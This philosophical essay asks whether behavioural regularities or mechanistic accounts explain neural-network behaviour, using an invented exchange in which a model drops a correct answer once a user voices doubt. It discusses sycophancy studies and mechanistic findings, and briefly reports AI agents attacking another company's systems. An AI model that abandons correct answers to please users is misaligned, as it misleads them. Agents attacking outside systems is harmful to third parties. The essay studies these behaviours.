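# Whether behavioural regularities can explain neural network behaviour, and what mechanistic accounts add

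## The question, the terms and an example

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by a training process, and a language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers write the training process but not the steps by which the finished model answers a question, and in almost all cases they do not know what those steps are (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). When a model does something unexpected, nobody can look up the line of code responsible. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading AI laboratory now has a team that tries to work out what its own models are doing. People can study a model from outside, by giving it many inputs and recording the outputs, or they can study the computation inside it. The two approaches lead to different answers about why a model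 did something, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of those answers explain anything.

### An invented example

In an invented exchange, a user asks a language model which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. The model answers Jupiter, which is correct. The user replies that this doesn't sound right and asks whether the model is sure. The model apologises and changes its answer to Saturn. The user has given no evidence and has not named another planet.

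Real models behave like this, some of them often. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Why did the model in the example change its answer? Four replies are possible:

- It usually changes its answer when users object (the regularity reply).
- It is sycophantic (the trait reply).
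- A feature inside the network that encodes the user's disagreement raises the probability of agreeing with the user (the mechanism reply).
- These weights, applied to this input, yield this output (the full-computation reply).

A behavioural regularity is a generalisation about which outputs a network gives to which inputs, without reference to what happens in between. Regularities are harder to state correctly than everyday wording suggests. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays of short conversations with eleven recent models, comparing each pushback line with a control that omitted only that line. On a set of 240 moral vignettes, "the user objects" covered at least two conditions with different effects. When the user asserted the opposite verdict fairly confidently, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more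 often than in the control. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without asserting another, the figure was 4.7 points. For Anthropic's haiku-4.5, the mild dispute had the larger effect, 21.7 points against 13.1, while Anthropic's opus-5 showed no change under either line. A generalisation about all objections could therefore be true on average but misleading about the planet exchange, where the user disputes the answer without proposing another.

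A trait is a broad disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Someone who calls the model sycophantic expects it not only to change its answers but also, for instance, to flatter a weak essay. The word is also a criticism, which may or may not be fair. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer when the user supplies no new information from giving up a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. The planet exchange is an example of the first, but a single exchange cannot show whether the model defers to people or just changes its answers readily, whether they are right or wrong. Even many exchanges may not show this if the test is poorly designed. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, caving in and self-correction look like two outcomes of one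 tendency to change the answer, but the two can be told apart once the model has room to reason.

A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the behaviour. The mechanism reply above is invented, like the exchange, but researchers have looked for real mechanisms of this kind. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three fairly small open models (7 to 9 billion weights). They found that when a user names a wrong answer, certain components early in the network carry that opinion and bias the later step that retrieves an answer. When the user only expresses doubt, a largely different set of components is involved, and they appear to suppress the original correct answer. Like any other empirical claim, a mechanism reply can be wrong in detail. If the planet exchange had taken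 place in one of those models, the reply above would probably need rewording, because the suppression of "Jupiter" would matter more than any pull towards agreement.

The full-computation reply is true and leaves nothing out. Its wording would also stay the same if the model had held firm.

### Two things to explain

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and the statements offered to explain it the explanans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the explanandum can be a particular event or something more general, such as a repeatable pattern. In the example, it could be the model's change from Jupiter to Saturn in this conversation, or its tendency to abandon correct answers when users object. Interpretability research, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, has a similar division.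 Sharkey and colleagues distinguish work on why a model made a particular decision from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model solves a general class of problems.

A regularity might explain the single output. The model usually gives way when users object, the user objected, and so it gave way. This has roughly the form that the philosopher Carl Hempel required of an explanation, a derivation from a law and particular conditions. Critics can reply that the explanation may be circular, because observers drew the generalisation from outputs of just this sort. The regularity cannot by itself explain the general pattern, because it is that pattern. A wider regularity could explain it. If the model revises its answer whenever later text contradicts earlier text, whoever wrote it, then giving way to objecting users is a special case. But the wider regularity would be a new claim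 that needs its own evidence, and one could still ask why it holds.

Chance complicates the question about the single output. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the same conversation were run again, it might end with "Jupiter". Some philosophers doubt that statistical theories explain individual outcomes and would say that they explain only the probabilities. On that view, the thing to be explained is the probability of "Saturn" after the user's objection, and nothing further explains why this run printed it.

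The network's training history may also explain the general pattern. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* mentions work that traced such reversals to a training signal that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. If so, training explains how the network acquired the tendency, while a mechanism would explain how the tendency operates now, and both accounts could be true. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* systematically sorts such differences between explanations in the field by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. Two people who disagree about how to explain the planet exchange may therefore be answering different questions.

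### Weights, activations, features and circuits

Before a language model processes a conversation, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network transforms these lists in a series of layers. The weights are numbers set during training. They determine how strongly each quantity in one layer affects the quantities in the next, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and they differ from input to input. Components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. At the end, the network assigns a score to every token that could come next, and the scores become probabilities. When the model switches from Jupiter to Saturn, its weights are the same as before, but its input is longer and now includes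 its first answer and the user's doubt.

A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the task, such as "the user disagrees". They look for patterns because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated properties. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers sometimes use the word for the pattern inside the network (the vehicle, in philosophers' language) and sometimes for the property that the pattern represents (its content). The distinction matters for the mechanism reply because a researcher might find a pattern that does push the model towards agreement, but mistakenly label it "disagreement" when it responds to question marks or an irritated tone.

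A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out one computation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", such a head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the word after the first, and raises the probability of "sat". This account applies to a very large number of texts and does not list any weights.

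Researchers need such an account even when they can read a network's weights. With the weights, they can recompute every activation for any input and alter any of them to see what happens, which neuroscientists cannot do for a brain. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that nobody they knew felt able to say how an image network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and elementary operations. Millière and Buckner make the same point about language models: one could write out the whole network as a single mathematical function, but that function would be useless on its own for explaining what the network does in a specific context.

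Lillicrap and Kording argue that neural networks are hard to understand because they are hard to describe compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and networks that play Go well reflect the complexity of the game. Much of what a capable network learns is detail about the world, which may not be compressible. They therefore suggest that, for now, people should seek to understand networks through their learning rules, which fit on a few pages. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic. It acknowledges that a satisfying description may not exist for every network, but expects that researchers can find one more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values.

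There have been successes with small networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect. One of a network's behaviours may also have a short description even if the network as a whole does not. For example, a model's knowledge of planets could be a collection of facts that can't be condensed, while its tendency to give way when doubted could still be described briefly.

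### Describing, predicting and explaining

A bird guide can accurately describe a species' appearance without explaining how the species came to look that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that true and well-supported statements may explain nothing.

We can also predict something without explaining it. From the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun, we can predict the pole's measured height. This calculation does not explain why the pole is that tall, because the shadow does not cause the height. Calculating the shadow's length from the pole's height uses the same laws of light, and most people accept that as an explanation because the pole causes the shadow.

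In the planet example, a log of a thousand conversations with a count of changed answers is a description. If an engineer uses the count to forecast how often the model will change its answer when a user objects next week, it serves as a prediction. The regularity may also explain the changed answers. The flagpole example doesn't rule this out, because a user's objection comes before the change and may well cause it, whereas a shadow has no effect on its pole. But the regularity doesn't include how the objection has its effect, and people disagree about whether an explanation must.

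Researchers who study the internals of neural networks do not always distinguish prediction from explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. By this definition, an accurate, detailed diagram of a circuit would not count as understanding if it helped nobody to predict, control or improve a model.

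### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument concerns what counts as an explanation. It can show that the regularity reply meets or fails some standard, and that the standard has odd consequences in other cases, but not that a particular model contains a feature for disagreement. Formal results are mathematical proofs of what someone could or could not infer about a network from its behaviour or its weights, given stated assumptions. How far they apply to a real language model depends on whether it meets those assumptions.

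Experiments on inputs change the text without changing the network. For the planet exchange, the simplest one deletes the user's objection and asks the question again. If the model still moves to Saturn just as often, the objection made no difference, which undermines the regularity reply. Huang and Zhang built their controls on this principle. Other versions change the wording of the objection or the difficulty of the question. These experiments can show which conditions in the text cause the answer to change, but not how the network produces that effect. They also work on models whose weights are secret.

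Experiments on internals address that gap, and different methods support claims of different strength. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three questions: whether the network encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm connects input to behaviour. To test for encoding, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond: the right instrument might recover the word from the ripples, though the word means nothing to the pond. To test for causes, researchers may disable a component (ablation), or copy its activations from one run into another and see whether the output follows (activation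 patching). Chen and colleagues used activation patching to copy the output of individual heads from before the user's objection into the run after it, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. To identify the algorithm, researchers need circuit analysis, in which they must explain what each part does and how the parts fit together.

Behavioural and mechanistic methods are less separate than this list suggests. Williams and colleagues argue that behavioural studies identify the phenomenon a mechanism is supposed to explain and limit which mechanisms are plausible. They also argue that researchers who patch or ablate a component still judge the result by the model's behaviour. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) likewise treats experiments with prompts and mechanistic interpretability as complementary.

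Researchers can test what internal tools add in practice by giving investigators the same model and the same puzzle, letting some use tools that examine the model's internals while others only read transcripts, and counting how often each group finds the right answer. This measures how much current tools help with a particular task. A poor result could mean that the internals hold little useful information, or that the tools are still too crude to extract it.

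Investigations of single incidents examine events that have already happened, often ones too rare for any established regularity to cover. After OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, investigators read the agents' written reasoning. Axios reports that they had so much evidence that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Investigators can test whether a proposed explanation fits an event outside the laboratory, but they usually lack the matched control that makes an experiment on the planet exchange so easy to interpret.

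## Hempel's model of explanation applied to a network

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) describes explanation across the sciences as deduction from general laws and particular conditions. The regularity reply to the planet exchange follows this pattern, which philosophers call the deductive-nomological, or D-N, model. "Nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

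Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room in the tube, so the mercury sinks. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did. The particular conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that someone put it in hot water. The laws describe how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together these statements entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise. In general form:

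- C1, C2, …, Ck (statements of particular conditions)
- L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)
- Therefore E (a description of what happened)

The C and L statements are the explanans, and E is the explanandum. Hempel and Oppenheim add four conditions of adequacy:

- **R1.** E must follow logically from the explanans.
- **R2.** The explanans must contain general laws, and the deduction must need them.
- **R3.** The explanans must have empirical content, so that experiment or observation could test it, at least in principle.
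- **R4.** The statements in the explanans must be true.

R4 requires a law to be true, not just well supported by the evidence available at the time. Bode's formula for the planets' distances from the sun had good support in the 1770s, but Neptune turned out not to fit it. On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, the formula was never a law, though people once had reason to think it was. Likewise, if a tester explains a model's behaviour by a regularity that next month's tests refute, the tester never had an explanation.

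Here is the planet exchange in D-N form:

- C1: The model gave a correct answer.
- C2: The user objected without offering evidence.
- L: Whenever a user objects without evidence to a correct answer from this model, the model changes its answer.
- Therefore E: The model changed its answer.

The deduction is valid, it needs L, and anyone with access to the model can test L. But suppose testers have recorded 100 such objections and the model changed its answer after 80 of them (all figures in this example are invented). Then L is false and the argument fails R4. The testers can either narrow the conditions until no exceptions remain or replace L with a statistical law. Even if L were true, the argument would not explain why the new answer was Saturn, because E does not mention Saturn. In the D-N model the explanandum is a sentence, and "the model changed its answer to Saturn" is a different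 sentence from E and needs stronger premises.

### Explanation and prediction

According to Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in when somebody produces the argument. We explain an event if we already know it happened and then find premises from which it follows, and we predict it if we derive it from those premises before it happens. They conclude that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

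Seventeen years later, Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* expressed part of the idea by distinguishing two kinds of why-question. Some ask for an explanation of a fact, and others ask for reasons to believe that something is a fact. Hempel argued that an adequate answer to the first kind must also be a potential answer to the second, so an adequate explanation of why a model changed its answer must also offer potential grounds for believing that it did.

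This thesis supports the reply that cites a regularity. The engineer who predicts how the answers will change next week already has the premises that would explain the change afterwards. Someone who accepts the thesis can still ask for better premises, but can't object that the regularity predicts the change without explaining it.

### When the law is statistical

The D-N model has no room for a law with exceptions. For such cases Hempel developed a second model, the inductive-statistical or I-S model, and Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguishes the two modes. The statistical version of the example runs:

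- The probability that this model changes a correct answer, given an objection without evidence, is 0.8.
- The user objected to a correct answer without offering evidence.
- Therefore, with strength 0.8, the model changed its answer.

Salmon points out in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* that an explanation on this account is still an argument, but an inductive probability now links the premises to the conclusion. Hempel wanted that probability to be high because the argument is supposed to show that the event was to be expected.

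Sorting the records by topic can produce a second argument that contradicts the first. Suppose 20 of the 100 objections concerned astronomy, and the model changed its answer after only 4 of those, but after 76 of the other 80. If these rates reflect real probabilities, the model keeps a correct answer about astronomy with probability 0.8 when a user objects. The user objected to such an answer, so, with strength 0.8, the model kept it. Both arguments have true premises, and they equally support contradictory conclusions. Deductive arguments can't conflict in this way, because true premises never entail contradictory conclusions.

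Hempel's remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity. If what the people giving the explanation accept at the time implies that the case belongs to a narrower class than the one in the statistical law, it must also imply that the probability in that class is the same as in the law. He made an exception for classes whose probability follows from mathematics alone. Otherwise one could always pick the class of objections after which the model changed its answer, where the probability of a change is trivially 1.

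Once the explainer knows the astronomy rate, the requirement rules out using 0.8 for the planet exchange. The explainer must then use 0.2, which is far too low to show that the change was to be expected. Someone who knows only the 0.8 rate therefore has an I-S explanation of the switch to Saturn, but loses it on learning the astronomy rate. Hempel accepted that I-S explanations are relative to what people know, and he reappraised the requirement in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968). Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, took this relativity as a reason to reject the account.

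The requirement of maximal specificity is especially demanding for language models. Anyone who can rerun the conversation a few hundred times can estimate how often the model abandons the answer "Jupiter" after exactly this text. Suppose the estimate is 0.55. This text defines a narrower class than astronomy questions, so the explanation can no longer use 0.8 or 0.2. Knowing the weights also rules out those broader rates, without any reruns, because the weights fix the probability of every possible reply. The requirement therefore pushes the explainer from a rate for objections in general towards a probability for one input, which is hardly a generalisation. Weather forecasters and doctors rarely face this problem so acutely, because they cannot repeat the same storm or the same patient's case.

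### Can a generalisation about one model be a law?

Both of Hempel's models need laws, and a true generalisation is not always a law. Hempel and Oppenheim imagine a basket that contains only red apples. "Every apple in the basket is red" is true and general, but it does not explain why a particular apple from the basket is red. Unlike such accidental generalisations, laws support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. In Hempel's later example, the members of a school board all happen to be bald, but this gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. But we can infer that the oxygen in a cold cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it under constant pressure, because it is a law that gases expand when heated that way.

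Some true generalisations about a network are also accidental. "The model changed its answer in every conversation of Tuesday's test" may be true, but it gives no reason to think that the model would have changed some other answer if a tester had included it on Tuesday. L, the generalisation about objections, might be a law. If it were, it would support the claim that the model would have abandoned a correct answer about rivers if the user had objected to it. Hempel admits that this contrast doesn't define a law, because applying it requires an understanding of counterfactuals, which are themselves a notorious problem.

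A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it can receive only a finite, though enormous, number of different texts. Hempel and Oppenheim would probably not deny that L is a law for that reason. They count "All robins' eggs are greenish-blue" as the right kind of statement, although the number of robins' eggs that will ever exist is presumably finite. Hempel's later condition is that a law must not be logically equivalent to a finite list of statements about individual cases. A claim about any conversation in which a user objects meets this condition, unlike a tally of 100 conversations, because people can hold such conversations any number of times.

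L's mention of one particular model is a more serious obstacle. In the 1948 account, a fundamental law contains no essential reference to any particular object, place or time. A generalisation that does, such as a true statement about how bodies fall on the moon, can only be a derivative law, which must follow from fundamental laws. L would have to be a derivative law. Read strictly, the formal definition would exclude it, because deducing L requires the model's weights, which are particular facts, as well as general laws. But the same strict reading seems to exclude Galileo's law of falling bodies, which Hempel and Oppenheim derive from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. In *Aspects*, Hempel is less strict. He writes that a generalisation can refer to an individual and still have explanatory power, and that we should not assume every law about an individual is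 derivable from fundamental ones.

Networks, unlike planets, also offer a way round the obstacle. A trained model is a file, and a company may run thousands of copies of it at once. Instead of naming the model, one can say that any network with this architecture and these weights changes its answer when a user objects. Numbers are not particular objects, so the rewritten generalisation could pass even the test for fundamental laws. Its status would then be odd, because what a network with given weights computes is a matter of mathematics. Establishing the claim for every possible objection would take a proof from the weights, and testers who have tried a hundred objections have no such proof. Much like Galileo before Newton, they have a well-tested generalisation about one object but no derivation of it.

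Hempel's worry about which words a law may contain also applies to networks. He discusses Nelson Goodman's proposal that we can project a generalisation from observed to unobserved cases when its terms have a good record in earlier projections. The word "objects", as in "the user objects", has a long record in generalisations about people but not in generalisations about networks. Huang and Zhang found that assertive and mild objections affect the same model very differently, which suggests that the everyday word may not pick out the right class of inputs for a law about networks.

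### Traits and the conjunction problem

The trait reply, that the model is sycophantic, cites a property and not a law. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had discussed explanations of this kind, such as the statement that a window broke because it was brittle. He regarded law statements as licences to infer one fact from another, and a disposition as something similar for a single object: the pane's brittleness entitles us to infer from the blow of a stone that the pane will break. Hempel replied that explanations by dispositions need general laws among their premises like any others. He noted that "this object is soluble in water" has two readings. It may attribute a property to the object, or it may be a generalisation about what happens whenever someone puts the object in enough water. On the first reading, a general law must connect the property with the behaviour:

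- C1: The model is sycophantic.
- C2: The user objected.
- L: Any sycophantic system changes its answer when a user objects.
- Therefore E: The model changed its answer.

This version of L names no particular model, which is an advantage over the regularity reply. But L may be true by definition. If "sycophantic" means only that a system changes its answers when users object, C1 is just the old regularity under a new name. The trait adds something if it has several independent symptoms. For example, if sycophantic systems also praise weak essays, then systems that change their answers when users object should praise weak essays too, and tests could show that they don't.

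However, a trait with several symptoms may be no more than a list of them. Hempel and Oppenheim found a general form of this problem when they considered how to explain laws. Kepler's laws of planetary motion can be derived from a statement that merely joins them to Boyle's law about gases, but this derivation does not explain them, whereas a derivation from Newton's laws does. Hempel and Oppenheim could not state a general criterion for the difference, so they called the problem open and restricted their precise definition of explanation to particular events.

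The same problem affects any attempt to explain a model's general tendency by a wider one. "The model gives way to objections and writes dates in the American style" entails that the model gives way to objections but doesn't explain why it does. The claim that the model revises its answer whenever later text contradicts earlier text seems more like Newton's laws than like that conjunction, but the D-N conditions don't account for the difference.

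Hempel's later discussion of Newton suggests a solution, though he does not offer it as one. Strictly speaking, Newton's theory does not entail Kepler's laws. It implies that the planets pull on each other, so their orbits are not exact ellipses, and it allows astronomers to calculate the deviations. A conjunction could not correct one of its own parts in this way, because it entails each of them. By analogy, we would have good reason to say that the claim about contradictory text explains the narrower regularity if it also predicted exceptions to it. For instance, it should predict that the model will keep its answer when a user sounds annoyed but contradicts nothing.

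### Three counterexamples

Critics of the D-N model have collected arguments that meet all four of its conditions but still fail to explain. Three of these counterexamples are standard, and each has a counterpart in a neural network.

A flagpole's height can be deduced from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Behavioural regularities can raise the same problem. Suppose a model apologises when, and only when, a user has objected. From that law, we can deduce the objection from the apology as validly as the apology from the objection, but the apology does not explain the objection that provoked it. Derivations from the model's internals can have this problem too. If a layer's arithmetic is reversible, we can deduce its inputs from its outputs and weights, but the outputs do not explain the inputs.

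Hempel knew about this asymmetry but doubted that it was important. His example was a pendulum, whose length and period can each be deduced from the other. People say that the length explains the period, perhaps because they think they can change the period by changing the length but not the reverse. Hempel objected that one can also change the period at will, by changing the length. This reply seems unconvincing because it concedes that the length is what one has to change. Similarly, an engineer can reduce apologies by removing the objections from the input, but can't prevent users from objecting by deleting apologies from the transcript.

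The second case concerns hexed salt. Someone casts a spell on some table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, since all salt does, so we can deduce the result from a true generalisation that mentions the spell. For the network, suppose L is true without exception. Then it is also true that the model changes its answer whenever a user whose name begins with J objects. If Jane objected, we can deduce that the model changed its answer, but her name had nothing to do with the outcome. The irrelevance is obvious in this example, but often it isn't. A tester who finds that the model changes its answer whenever users write "are you sure?" doesn't yet know whether the wording is part of the explanation or as irrelevant as the spell.

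The third case is the barometer. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, suppose a company runs a separate program that flags annoyed users before the model replies, and the model never receives the flag. If the model changes its answer after every flag, we can deduce the change from the flag, but the flag doesn't cause the change, because the user's objection causes both. The model's own apology is a less clear example. It comes before the new answer and might be only a symptom of whatever produces the change. But a language model takes the text it has already written as input for the next word, so the apology might also help cause the change. The deduction meets the D-N conditions whether or not the apology has any effect.

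The barometer problem can also arise for laws about a network's internals. A law connecting a probe's reading with the changed answer could be true, but it wouldn't explain the change if the network doesn't use what the probe detects.

### Deriving an output from the weights

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that networks are explainable by Hempel's standard however complicated they become. Their example is a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 images. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories of density.

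To explain why the network put a particular image in a particular category, Erasmus and colleagues list the numbers that represent the image, the architecture, and the weight on every connection. They add the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class, and the classification then follows deductively. The list is enormous, but they argue that adding complexity to an explanation does not stop it from being an explanation, though it may make it harder to understand or worse in other ways. They call this the indefeasibility thesis. Their argument is that if a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from any larger set of laws that entails the first one. People still lack understanding of large networks, and Erasmus and colleagues reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

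They also discuss hexed salt, arguing that adding a spell to a sound explanation makes it worse without making it fail, and that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way the spell is. This second claim seems hasty, because many units may output zero during any one classification, and the weights that multiply those zeros contribute nothing to the result. A full list of weights still includes them and doesn't show which weights made a difference.

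Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants that the D-N model applies to networks but denies that this settles whether they are explainable. He uses Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, on which explanations are better when they derive more phenomena from fewer patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, projectiles and tides with a few premises. The mammogram network does one narrow task, and its description needs a huge number of premises. Prasetya concludes that this description does not count as an explanation by Kitcher's standard.

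Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that a less unifying derivation is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. They add that Kitcher's standard applies to whole theories, not to single arguments, and that research on networks does contain some unifying patterns. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights during training, is part of the analysis of many different systems, and the same 18-layer architecture can sort images into more than a thousand categories. The point about single arguments is fair, but Prasetya's main complaint remains, because a training procedure shared by many networks does not reduce the number of premises needed to derive this one classification.

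Páez gives a more hostile reply in *Axe the X in XAI*, calling the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable either trivial or false. It is trivial if it means only that something in the machine produces each output, and false if it means that people can always give a true explanatory description. His best argument is that the weights are not the lawlike premises Erasmus and colleagues take them to be, because a list of weights is a conjunction of particular facts about one artefact. Hempel explicitly denied that laws are "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data", and Páez considers this decisive.

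The objection is right about the weights, but the derivation can survive it. Weights belong among the particular conditions, and the D-N model sets no limit on how many of those an explanation may have. The general premises then have to come from elsewhere. For the planet exchange, with software that always picks the highest-scoring token, the argument might run:

- C1: The computer was running a network with this architecture and these weights.
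- C2: The input was this conversation, up to and including the user's objection.
- L: Computers of this kind carry out the arithmetic that their programs specify.
- Therefore E: The reply named Saturn.

The argument needs L, even though L looks unremarkable. Hempel and Oppenheim require that E not follow from the particular conditions alone, and they point out that the general premises must therefore have factual content. Arithmetic alone doesn't provide that content, because it determines what a network with these weights would compute, not what a physical machine will print. If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the argument becomes an I-S explanation, and the weights supply the exact probability.

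Páez's other arguments vary in strength. He says that nobody can verify the values in the hidden layers, and that many different settings of the weights would perform equally well, so no one can tell which setting produced the output. This confuses inferring a network's weights with reading them. It may well be impossible to infer the weights from the training data, but developers can read them from the file, as can anyone else if the model is open. The complaint is fair for users of a closed model.

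Páez is more persuasive about statistics. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that facts about the training procedure and the training data can give an I-S explanation of why a network is accurate. Páez objects that this replaces Hempel's explanandum, a particular event, with an accuracy rate, and that no one has said how details of training become statistical laws. He adds that a high rate of correct answers doesn't show how the network reached a particular one. The same criticism applies to the 80% figure for changed answers, which gives a reason to expect a change after an objection but no information about how the change came about. Hempel would reply that his models don't require that information.

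### Two derivations of one answer

We can now derive the planet exchange either from a behavioural regularity or from the weights. If the regularity is true and lawlike, both derivations meet R1 to R4. They are also more closely related than they look, because, as Hempel observed, every D-N explanation implies a minimal covering law that whenever conditions of the kind used in the explanation hold, an event of the kind explained occurs. His example is ice floating in a beaker of water. The water level stays the same as the ice melts, and we can deduce this from Archimedes' principle, the conservation of mass and a few other laws. Together, those laws imply a much weaker one, that the water level never changes when floating ice melts in a glass at room temperature, and this weaker law is enough to derive the result.

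We can apply Hempel's observation to the weights to get the law that whenever this model receives this conversation, it outputs "Saturn". This law is the narrowest kind of behavioural regularity. Someone who has derived the output from billions of weights could replace them all with this law and still have an argument that satisfies the D-N conditions.

Hempel valued theories that cover more kinds of case, and theories that show why an older generalisation holds only approximately. These preferences do not settle the choice between the two derivations either. The weights cover everything the model does but apply only to copies of that model, whereas a regularity about objections might hold for many models whose weights have nothing in common. Someone studying the weights could in principle find that the regularity breaks down for astronomy, but so could someone who asked the model enough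 astronomy questions. Choosing the better explanation therefore requires a standard that is not in the schema. The flagpole, salt and barometer examples suggest that this standard will have to do with what causes the output.

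## The charge of circularity

People who reject the regularity reply often object that it is circular to say the model changed its answer because it tends to change its answers. They may mean any of three things, and a good answer to one may not work against another. The first objection is about evidence, because testers know of the tendency only from watching the model behave this way. The second is about meaning, because a word such as "sycophantic" may only rename the behaviour. The third is about metaphysics. If a law is only a pattern in what happens, then what happens makes the law true, and it seems that the law cannot also explain what happens.

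### Evidence from the event itself

Suppose an engineer reads the planet exchange, concludes that the model tends to give way when users express doubt, and cites this tendency to explain the exchange. Her only evidence for the explanation is the event she is explaining. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, meaning that when someone offers one, the event's occurrence is all the evidence there is for one of its premises, or an indispensable part of that evidence.

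Astronomers give explanations of this kind. They explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by saying that its atmosphere contains hydrogen, helium and calcium, which absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be their only evidence that this star contains those elements.

Hempel did not think this made the explanation circular, because he distinguished explaining a fact from giving reasons to believe it. If someone doubted that the lines existed, it would be circular to argue for them from the elements and for the elements from the lines. But a person who asks why the model changed its answer already accepts that it did. The change is evidence for one of the premises, not a premise itself, so nobody is using the event to explain itself.

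A self-evidencing explanation can still have weak support. The astronomers' explanation is strong because their background theory may imply that those lines appear only if those elements are present. The engineer has no such theory. The model might have changed its answer because the software picked an unlikely token, or because the model reconsiders any answer when the conversation continues. So far, her explanation is little better than a guess, even though it isn't circular.

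The engineer can improve her explanation by finding other evidence for the same premise. In Hempel's example, many people receive intense ultraviolet radiation without developing skin cancer, so radiation alone doesn't explain why a particular exposed person did. He suggests that the full explanation also includes the premise that this person was sensitive to radiation. The cancer may be the only evidence for that premise today, but someone might invent an independent test for sensitivity. Independent tests of a language model already exist and are easy to run. The engineer can rerun the planet exchange with and without the objection, or object to the model's answers about rivers.

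### Old prompts and new ones

The planet exchange matters much less as evidence when there is a log of many conversations. In the invented log, the model changed its answer after 80 of 100 objections. If the planet exchange is one of the 80, removing it leaves 79 changes in 99 conversations, which is still about 80%. The exchange is then dispensable as evidence for the rate, so an explanation that cites the rate is not self-evidencing by Hempel's definition.

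The objection about evidence becomes serious when testers adjust a generalisation to fit the log. To eliminate the 20 exceptions, they might record ten yes-or-no facts about each conversation, such as whether the topic was astronomy or whether the objection ended in a question mark. Ten such facts allow 1,024 combinations, so most of the 100 conversations could have a unique combination. A rule that listed the right combinations would then fit the log perfectly, even if the model had changed its answers at random. Such a rule fits the planet exchange only because the testers already knew how it ended.

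The usual remedy is to settle the rule on one set of prompts and test it on another. A rule that only records the old outcomes will probably do no better on new prompts than always guessing the more common outcome. If a rule does predict the new outcomes, it cannot have been worded to fit them, because it was settled first. If the planet exchange is among the new prompts, the testers can then explain it by a rule that they already had good reason to believe and could have used to predict the change.

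On Hempel's view, the rule explains the exchange and the log does not, because the log contains no law. He discusses Israel Scheffler's observation that data can support a prediction without explaining why the prediction came true. If many pieces of metal have resisted electric current more when heated, we have good reason to expect the same of the next piece, but the earlier measurements don't explain why it happens.

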